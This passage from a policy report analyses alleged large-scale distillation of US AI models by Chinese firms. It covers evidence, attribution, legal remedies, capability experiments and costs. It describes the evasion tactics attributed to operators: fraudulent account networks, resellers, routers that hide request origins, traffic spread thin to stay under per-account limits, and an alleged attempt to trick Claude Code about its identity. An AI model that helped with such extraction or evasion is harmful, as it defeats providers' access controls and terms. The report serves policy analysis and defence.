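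DeepSeek wrote in a peer-reviewed paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, that it had trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly, but DeepSeek denied adding such answers on purpose. It also told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

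The denial about reasoning is fairly plausible. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1, its leading reasoning model at the time, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it. The paper also describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without worked examples. But DeepSeek could have used OpenAI's models in other ways, such as to grade answers.

Some US accounts go beyond this evidence. Yusuf Mahmood, a policy researcher, told a House committee in written testimony that DeepSeek created R1 through a distillation attack, and that DeepSeek's own paper described using external data to improve the model. External data could come from many places, including the open web, so that description is not an admission that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models.

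### OpenAI's memo and Anthropic's counts

In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of US laboratories. Reuters journalists Seetharaman and Arámburo quote OpenAI's claim that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, using third-party routers to hide where requests came from. According to Just Security's account of the memo, the employees had also written code to collect outputs automatically. These claims concern the training of R1's successors, so they do not settle how DeepSeek made R1.

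Eleven days later, Anthropic published much more detail, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (an exchange is roughly one request and its answer). Lawfare reports that in June Anthropic told US lawmakers about a larger campaign by operators "affiliated with Alibaba and Alibaba Qwen". Qwen is Alibaba's AI laboratory.

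| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts | What the operators reportedly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewrites |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Part of the 24,000 (hundreds) | Agent skills, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 | Coding by agents, use of software tools |
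| Alibaba | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | Agent reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

DeepSeek attracts the most public attention, but it accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges in the February disclosure, while MiniMax accounts for almost 80%. The counts are only a rough guide to how much each company gained, because one exchange might be a short grade and another a long piece of code, and the campaigns ran for different periods.

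Anthropic first had to decide which requests were distillation. Tens of thousands of variations on a request for careful data analysis, sent through hundreds of coordinated accounts and aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is building a training set, even though any one of them looks harmless alone. Anthropic believes the operators wanted either good answers to train on or large numbers of new tasks for reinforcement learning. New tasks would help even a developer whose model has to generate its own attempts at them.

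It then had to work out who was behind the accounts. Anthropic compared internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests and the infrastructure that the accounts used. In some cases other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms. It describes the link to each company as follows:

- **DeepSeek.** Accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Request data led to specific researchers at the company.
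- **Moonshot.** Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- **MiniMax.** Request data and infrastructure pointed to the company, and the timing fitted its public product plans. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions. The evidence is strong if Anthropic has described it accurately, because a match with named staff is unlikely to be a coincidence. But Anthropic has not published the underlying records, and it competes with these companies and advocates tighter chip controls. The number of exchanges is less certain than the identity of the companies, because one reseller's network mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and Anthropic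 had to judge which requests belonged to which buyer.

SCSP treats all the figures as providers' allegations, not verified counts. It gives a combined total of at least 44.8 million exchanges, although the four company figures add up to 45.35 million. The difference probably comes from rounding the February total down to 16 million.

Helen Toner (2026) notes in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, had published information about distillation by Chinese firms. Toner, who leads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil US models, but she is much less sure how much it helps them.

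According to Lawfare, Anthropic warned in its June letter that the Alibaba campaign would help Chinese companies reach the cyber capabilities of Mythos Preview sooner and would help China's military. Anthropic also called the campaign "brazen" for coming only weeks after the White House had promised to fight distillation. By Anthropic's own dates, however, the campaign began on 22 April, the day before the White House memorandum, and continued after it until 5 June.

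### The US government's accusations

Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued the White House memorandum, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. He told federal agencies that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil US models. Asia Times reports that he described them as using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and techniques for extracting proprietary information from the models.

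Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that Kratsios argued distilled models only appear to match US ones and rest on "fragile foundations". He also promised the government would share intelligence about the campaigns with US AI companies and help them develop defences. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that a State Department cable soon afterwards accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by name.

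The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai described the memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls and attributed the US response to unease about Chinese progress, especially in open-source models. That may well be one of the motives, but it isn't evidence of whether the campaigns took place.

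Kratsios was more specific in July, when he said Moonshot had tried to extract proprietary functions from Anthropic's Fable model, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. The most detailed government account, the joint advisory AA26-251A of 8 September 2026, also mentions Moonshot's Kimi K3.

The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation issued that advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse all six companies of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI model development, a far stronger claim than Toner's view that it is unlikely to be even the main factor.

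The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o to train the earlier Kimi K2. StepFun allegedly used several Claude and GPT models to make its Step 4 model better at coding and acting as an agent. Alibaba allegedly sought software engineering and customer service skills, among others. The agencies also say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its internal software work and tried to trick it into treating itself as a MiniMax product. Using Claude Code to write software is distillation only if MiniMax also trained on the results.

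The agencies' account of DeepSeek contains inconsistent dates. They list twelve US models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek could not have used either to train the original R1, which it released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek updated both during 2025, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period the agencies give. The list is therefore poor evidence about how DeepSeek made the original R1.

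The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to download. Developers can run it on their own chips to generate training data, without an OpenAI account. The list also includes models that Moonshot could have used only through forbidden access.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from distillation, but they do not estimate that cost. DeepSeek had already stated in its V3 technical report that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was never the full cost of developing the model, with or without distillation.

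It is hard to judge how much the advisory adds to the companies' earlier disclosures. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises parts of the advisory that closely follow Anthropic's February account, including MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours. The agencies may have their own intelligence that they can't publish, but the advisory should not count as independent confirmation on such points.

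They are more cautious about the Chinese government, saying only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence of state direction. Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

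### What Chinese documents record

Evidence from Chinese sources does not depend on US companies' private logs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and published its findings in November 2026 (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026). It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with Chinese companies developing software to automate it and specialist workers preparing the training material.

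Several of the papers describe exactly what the researchers did:

- Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further, in a paper from November 2024.
- Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models, in a paper from April 2025.
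- Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. The plans helped train a smaller model to organise such work, in a paper from February 2026.

These projects are far smaller than the alleged campaigns. The first paper used 5,000 answers, and Anthropic's figure for Alibaba is more than 5,000 times that. The papers show that Chinese researchers, including Alibaba's own, openly trained models on the outputs of US models, but they do not confirm that Alibaba ran the campaign against Claude.

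A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of chips because an American model can answer a hard question once, and a Chinese team can keep the answer and use it many times to train a local model. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

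Reuters found that the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing. But the government documents do not instruct companies to distil American models. The documents fit the agencies' claim that the government knew about the campaigns better than a claim that Beijing directed them.

Chinese military researchers have also trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Such a project might need to teach a model only a narrow skill, perhaps with only a few thousand good examples.

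### Why a determined buyer is hard to exclude

Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Chinese developers allegedly buy access from resellers. These resellers, which the US agencies call "transfer stations", hold accounts with US providers and pass customers' requests through them. The provider sees the reseller's account but may not directly see the customer behind it.

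The resellers charge a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's summary of the advisory. This may be partly because a premium subscription costs the same however heavily someone uses it, up to its limits. The agencies say Chinese companies bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The restrictions therefore do not seem to have made access more expensive for these buyers, though resold answers may be less reliable.

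The number of accounts also makes it hard to spot heavy use. The Alibaba campaign's 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days came to about 640,000 a day, or only about 26 for each of the 25,000 accounts. An ordinary programmer could send that many. A per-account limit strict enough to stop the campaign would also block a great many legitimate customers.

Anthropic looks for accounts that are working together, but banning them may not end a distillation campaign. It reports that when it bans one account, another takes its place, and that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The networks also spread their traffic across other companies' cloud platforms, so one provider may see only part of it. A ban also can't recover answers that the buyer has already saved.

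Chip smugglers face more practical obstacles than resellers, who only have to send text. Like resellers, smugglers can hide behind a shell company, but they have to buy the chips, get them across borders and house them somewhere. Customs officers might intercept a shipment, and inspectors might find the data centre.

Providers could demand more proof of identity from every customer, though this has a commercial cost. Toner warns that many ways of restricting distillation would also flag legitimate activity and interfere with ordinary business. A company that wants millions of users can't investigate each one as closely as a chip maker might investigate a buyer of 10,000 chips.

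Resale also makes providers more likely to mistake ordinary use for distillation. SCSP cautions that a customer of a transfer station is not necessarily distilling anything. Many may just want to use Claude or ChatGPT from a country where the provider doesn't offer it. An account can therefore break the provider's regional rules without being used for distillation.

Access controls are probably better at limiting the size of a campaign than at preventing one. Millions of similar requests leave a pattern, and Anthropic found four such campaigns. A project with 5,000 requests on varied subjects would leave much less evidence. Attackers who want one narrow skill are therefore the hardest to exclude, and they also need the fewest chips to train the student model.

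All six companies train and run their own models, however, so their conduct shows that developers use distillation alongside their own computing power rather than to do without chips. It does not establish whether distillation explains most of their progress.

### The legal position

Distillation is a standard technique, and no general law bans it. Toner says academic researchers commonly distil commercial models, and that people largely accept this as long as the researchers aren't building a commercial competitor. SCSP's concern is unauthorised distillation, where developers use deception or get around access controls to copy a competitor's capabilities.

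The clearest legal complaint is breach of contract. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's terms restrict customers' use of outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic's restrict training a competing system without permission. According to Toner, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that the distillation they detected broke their terms.

Winning such a case could be difficult. If a reseller opened the accounts, the developer that received the answers may never have agreed to the provider's terms. A US company would also struggle to collect damages from a developer whose staff and assets were in China, even if that developer had agreed to the terms. The company can close accounts without going to court, but that is a weak penalty when the developer can regain access through a reseller.

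Intellectual-property claims are less certain. Toner suggests that distillation could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means, to the extent that it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data. The argument seems stronger for reasoning that the provider hides than for answers it sells to every customer. Copyright seems less promising in the United States, because it protects only works with a human author there, and much of what a model writes may have none.

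Linwei Ding's theft of secrets from Google was a more familiar kind of case than distillation. Toner describes him as the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Ding copied files that Google had never offered to anyone outside the company, whereas a distiller usually pays for answers that the provider is willing to sell. The dispute in distillation is over who bought the answers and how they used them.

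US and Chinese officials discussed the issue in Chengdu in July 2026, according to AsiaOne. US Commerce Department officials warned that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI. It said it was open to acting in cases that did amount to theft, but made no concrete commitments.

US lawmakers are considering penalties that would not require a provider to sue. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions against those responsible for such campaigns, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

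## How much capability does distillation deliver?

Distillation adds the most capability when the student model is already strong and its developer wants a narrow skill. A student with broad knowledge from pre-training can learn to reason through competition mathematics from a few billion tokens of a teacher's text. A weak student picks up the teacher's style much more easily than its knowledge.

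### Early imitations of ChatGPT

In early 2023, many people thought free models could catch up with ChatGPT by imitating it cheaply. Vicuna's developers claimed that their small model, trained on ChatGPT conversations, reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on three base models, which had only been pre-trained. These were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion.

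They fine-tuned the models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. The broad data came mostly from conversations users had posted online. The narrow data consisted of about 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia.

In a blind comparison, about 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The imitations compared much less favorably with ChatGPT on the Natural Questions benchmark, where ChatGPT scored 31.

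| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow factual questions | 22 | 27 |

Broad imitation made both models worse at factual questions, while narrow imitation closed 64% of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT. The crowd workers had apparently responded to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time and the imitation model did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, although the imitation model's facts were less reliable than ChatGPT's.

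Gudibande and colleagues think a model gets most of its capabilities from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on what it already knows. Their results fit this view, since adding more broad data did little to improve benchmark scores, while using a larger base model improved them steadily. They concluded that matching ChatGPT across all tasks would take either a better base model or a far larger and more varied set of ChatGPT's answers.

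The study is a poor guide to what distillation can do now. LLaMA 13B was much weaker than today's free models, and ChatGPT's answers did not contain long reasoning for a student model to copy.

### Reasoning copied from DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares distillation with reinforcement learning on two 32-billion-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. DeepSeek trained one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. It fine-tuned the other on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning.

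| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | R1 (the teacher) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 78% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% | 47% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 43% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 66% |

The last column shows how much of the gap between the reinforcement-learning student and R1 the distilled student closed. The distilled student scored higher than the reinforcement-learning student on every test, but the comparison leaves out the computing power DeepSeek had already used to train R1. It also shows how much capability the student started with, because reinforcement learning without a teacher took a Qwen model of this size to 47% on AIME, about two-thirds of the distilled model's score. DeepSeek expected reinforcement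 learning after distillation to raise the scores substantially, but left that for others to try.

DeepSeek also used the same 800,000 examples to train student models of other sizes, including some from Meta's Llama family. The table compares these students with two leading US models of 2024.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
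| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 65.0% | 38.9% |

The smallest student beat both US models at competition mathematics but got only about half of Claude's score in science, so its AIME score alone makes it look much more capable than it is. The Llama student has five times as many weights as the 14-billion-weight Qwen but did no better on AIME, so size doesn't fully measure the ability a student has before distillation. Alibaba may have put more mathematics into Qwen's pre-training, which would help explain the result.

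### Good models that teach badly

A distiller can't simply choose the most capable teacher. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on what makes good reasoning data. They changed one step of the data-production process at a time, usually produced 31,600 examples, and fine-tuned the same student on them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions.

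The study compared R1 as a teacher with Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. R1 outperformed QwQ by 8% on GPQA Diamond and by 23% on JEEBench, another science test, but QwQ's students had higher average scores than R1's. The first row of the table averages the study's scores for the student before distillation.

| Fine-tuning data | Programming tests | Mathematics tests | Science tests |
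|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 46.3 | 29.3 |
| Programming examples from QwQ | 29.5 | 58.7 | 44.6 |
| Programming examples from R1 | 27.2 | 54.7 | 46.5 |
| Programming examples from Phi-4 | 0.5 | 52.1 | 37.2 |
| Mathematics examples from QwQ | 10.9 | 71.6 | 53.2 |
| Mathematics examples from R1 | 14.9 | 64.8 | 46.7 |
| Mathematics examples from Phi-4 | 7.1 | 49.0 | 38.2 |

Training on Phi-4's programming examples almost completely destroyed the student's ability to program. A loss that severe may be due more to the format of the answers than to their quality. QwQ and the student both come from Alibaba's Qwen family, which might have made QwQ's text easier to learn from.

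The table also shows that skills carry over unevenly. Programming examples improved the student's mathematics, but mathematics examples from any of the three teachers made it worse at programming. A distiller who wants a broadly capable model therefore has to choose examples that cover each skill.

Guha and colleagues then scaled up the process to 1.2 million examples covering mathematics, programming and science. The student's average over twelve tests rose from 24.0 to 55.3, and its score on AIME 2025 rose from 8.0% to 53.3%. Its score on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which demands specialist knowledge, fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. The ChatGPT imitations showed much the same pattern, but with a far weaker student and teacher.

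Some of the paper's findings make a distiller's work easier. Asking the teacher the same question 16 times effectively enlarged the data set, and throwing out doubtful answers did not help significantly. The choice of questions mattered more. For programming, two good sources of questions beat a mixture of sixteen by about five points.

*Distillation Scaling Laws*, a 2025 Apple study by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, found that a better teacher can produce a worse student, even when both learn from the same kind of data. The students learned to match the teacher's full probabilities, and the models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights. As the teacher improved, the student improved at first, then levelled off and eventually got worse. The researchers call this the capacity gap. A stronger teacher's probabilities are harder to reproduce, and at some point the student can no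 longer benefit from them.

The best closed model may be the wrong teacher for a small student. Blocking access to that model might not deprive a distiller of much, since anyone can download QwQ and R1. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify and experiment with them.

### How much computing power it saves

Busbridge and colleagues also worked out when distillation uses less computing power than ordinary training. They measure a model by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. For ordinary training, the loss follows

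L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The other symbols are constants estimated from experiments. More data shrinks the term with D but not the one with N, so a model of a given size can't get below a certain loss, however much data it trains on.

A teacher can help the student approach that limit with less data. But Busbridge and colleagues found that, with enough data and computing power, distillation can't produce a lower loss than ordinary training. Distillation is more efficient only up to an amount of student training that increases with the student's size, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. An adversarial distiller always meets the second condition, because the provider has already paid for the teacher. However, the students in the study learned from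 the teacher's full probabilities, which outsiders rarely get, so the study doesn't directly measure what outsiders would save.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes a rougher estimate from real models. Judging by R1's Qwen students, distillation replaced several times the pre-training compute on GPQA, and a hundred times or more on MATH. Epoch AI is suspicious of such a large difference between tests and looks for evidence on broader ability:

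- **Olmo 3.** It outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of the recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit on what it contributed.
- **OpenAI's "mini" models.** They probably have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models often do worse on tests of knowledge.

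Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The savings could be much larger for a narrow skill. The estimate is fragile because it combines savings in tokens with savings in weights, and because OpenAI had full access to its own teacher models.

A several-fold saving is close to the one in the earlier invented example, where distillation cut the chips needed for training from 10,000 to 4,000. The attacker still needed thousands of chips, and could afford to pay more to unlock each one. Real developers seem to be in a similar position. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined, so by Epoch AI's estimate distillation would narrow that gap but not close it.

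### What explains Chinese progress?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US ones, AsiaOne reports. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave figures, and both claims may be true. If distillation accounted for 40% of the progress and each of the other four factors for 15%, it would be the main reason as well as one factor among several.

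The timing weakens the official's claim. By SCSP's figures, the US lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index had already fallen from about 26 points to about three when R1 came out in January 2025. The US agencies' advisory describes campaigns dating to at least late 2024. Unless those campaigns started much earlier, most of the narrowing came before them. Chinese developers may have distilled GPT-4 before then, and the later campaigns may have kept the gap from growing, but the official would need evidence of either.

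CNAS infers a large effect from how much the companies invested, arguing that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for capable firms in a fiercely competitive market to run such elaborate campaigns for nothing. This is a good reason to think that distillation is worth more to them than it costs, but it may not cost much. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, the 400 billion tokens in Lambert's upper estimate for the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February would cost $4 million. MiniMax alone spent about $141 million on R&D compute in a year, so a modest improvement would justify the expense.

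CNAS supports its inference with three other kinds of evidence, including remarks by Chinese researchers. Wang Xiang of Fudan University, for example, wrote that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". Such remarks suggest that distillation is common, but they don't measure its effect. CNAS also cites Epoch AI's estimates, which point to a meaningful but limited saving.

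Its remaining evidence is that China has few companies selling expert-written training data, so developers may depend on US models for such data. Interconnected, a blog whose writer visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, found the same shortage. One team had tried Chinese data suppliers and considered them a waste of time. But the blog argues that a data industry is far easier to build than a chip industry, so losing access to US models would only be a temporary setback. It predicts that independent developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would suffer more than those inside big technology companies, which have data from their other businesses. Anthropic's accusation that Alibaba ran the largest distillation campaign doesn't fit this prediction very well, because Alibaba is one of those big companies.

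Lambert thinks the effect of distillation is shrinking as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. This is plausible, but the effect could still be large. Reinforcement learning works better when the model is already good at the start, so part of the gain that developers credit to it may depend on examples from the teacher model. Lambert also expects distillation to be very useful when developers move a model into a new field, such as the research-level physics in the CritPt test, where US models are far ahead.

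Lambert's view also conflicts with the US agencies' allegation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. He argues that K3 came out too soon after Fable for training on Fable's outputs to have had much effect. Moonshot's training records could settle this, but they are not public.

A researcher at the AI company Zyphra who blogs as Beren goes further and says that Chinese laboratories could manage without distillation. A developer with no teacher model could have its own model attempt each problem many times, then train it on the successful attempts. Beren's main evidence is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% through reinforcement learning alone.

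A model can learn to reason without a reasoning model to copy. R1-Zero's base model may have been trained on other models' reasoning from the web, so DeepSeek also tested reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-following version, though the gain was much smaller than R1-Zero's.

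Beren concedes that learning from the model's own successes is "a bit inefficient in compute", which is a serious drawback for developers short of chips. If they lost access to US teacher models, they would need more computing power to get the same results, and would have more reason to break governed chips.

The experiments make it plausible that distillation greatly improves particular skills, especially ones a developer has not worked on before. No public evidence shows that distillation is the main cause of China's overall AI progress.

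### The seven-month lag

Epoch AI estimates from its index that Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the lag has ranged from four to 14 months. These estimates use scores up to December 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2, released that month, scored 144.6, slightly below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, which was released almost eight months earlier.

Gemini 3 Pro, then the leading US model, scored 154.0, about nine points above the best Chinese models. That lead was roughly three times what it had been when R1 came out, so the gap in points grew during 2025, while the alleged campaigns were under way. They may still have helped the Chinese models, since the gap might have grown more without them.

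Small errors in the scores can change the estimated lag by months. Allowing for error, Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-V3.2's score between 141.0 and 147.2 and o3's between 144.5 and 148.8, so o3 may not have been ahead.

The seven-month average is also weak evidence of the gap in late 2026. It predates Kimi K3 and Alibaba's alleged campaign, and the best US score has since risen by about 20 points. At that pace, a seven-month lag would mean a gap of about 12 points. Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's founder and chief scientist, has said the gap between US and Chinese AI may be widening.

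Even a perfectly measured lag couldn't show how much distillation contributed. For example, Chinese models would be seven months behind if distillation cut a 12-month lag by five months, or if it cut an eight-month lag by one.

Several other things affect the lag in the same way. Developers can learn a lot just from knowing that something is possible. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several laboratories released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. The lag also depends on when companies choose to release their models and which tests the index includes. Lambert argues on Interconnects that Chinese developers look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are because they approach benchmarks differently.

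Comparing individual tests doesn't show how much capability comes from distillation. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to US ones on science, mathematics and software engineering than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. This could be because technical skills are easier to distil, or because Chinese developers put their limited resources into the most profitable skills.

Comparing companies is no more reliable, because a company that never used Claude may still have distilled it indirectly, through another developer's model. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which lets others distil those models.

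### Experiments that could separate the causes

The most direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice under otherwise identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. According to CNAS, outsiders can't do this because they don't have the developer's base model, its private training data or the distilled data. Each training run would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and possibly more than $1 billion by 2027.

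A smaller experiment could answer much of the question. Researchers could take a published base model and fine-tune one copy on a closed US model's answers, another on a published Chinese model's answers, and a third on the base model's own successful attempts. All the copies would then get the same reinforcement learning. If the US model proved no better a teacher than the Chinese one, cutting off access to US models would do little. If the copy without a teacher fell behind, they could continue its reinforcement learning until it caught up. The extra chip-hours would measure the computing power the teacher had saved.

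A US developer could run this experiment without breaking anyone's terms by using its own model as the closed teacher. The results might not hold for larger models or longer tasks. For instance, CNAS expects an outside grader to have a very different effect on problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve than on problems that take 10 million.

A successful block on distillation would also provide evidence. If Interconnected's argument is right and US providers shut out all Chinese developers at once, the independent companies would fall behind Alibaba and ByteDance for a while and then recover. Researchers could check this against the index, provided the block held and the independents weren't learning from other companies' distilled models.

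## How do theft and distillation compare in cost with breaking chips?

A state that wants one copy of a frontier model can probably steal it for less than a tenth of what it would cost to train one on broken chips. Distilling a narrow skill costs even less. The comparison changes for attackers who need tens of thousands of chips whichever method they use. The figures are not equally reliable. AI companies publish their token prices, but attackers' budgets are expert estimates, and the price of breaking a governed chip is mostly guesswork.

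### The free alternative

An attacker who is content with an open-weight model can download one instead of stealing a model, distilling one or breaking chips, and pay only for the hardware to run it. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

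The lag seems to be longer for cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, trailed by four to seven months, and earlier open-weight models by six to ten. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models.

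On other measures there is almost no gap. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, and its weights are free to download, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. In October 2026 its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot promised to publish K3.1 Pro's weights too, by 4 November, according to *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* by the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

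An attacker should therefore pay only for the frontier model's advantage over free models. If that advantage is worth g dollars a month and free models are L months behind, a stolen copy is worth at most g × L, because after L months anyone can download a model as good. An attacker who would gain $1 million a month should pay at most $4 million for general ability, where the lag is four months, or $7 million for cyber skills, where it is seven.

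### Buying a teacher's answers

Lambert estimated on Interconnects that the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns, which Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, involved 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At an illustrative $15 to $25 per million tokens, the campaigns would have cost about $2 million to $10 million. That price range is consistent with an earlier Anthropic rate card, which listed Claude Opus 4.7 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The average price is $15 if half the tokens are input and $25 if all are output.

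Prices have changed since then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Willison reports the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, and half those prices for Opus 5.5 and, from December, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

| What the distiller buys | Price per million tokens | 150 billion tokens | 400 billion tokens |
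|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, nine-tenths input | $11.20 | $1.7 million | $4.5 million |
| Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Carbon, all output | $20 | $3 million | $8 million |
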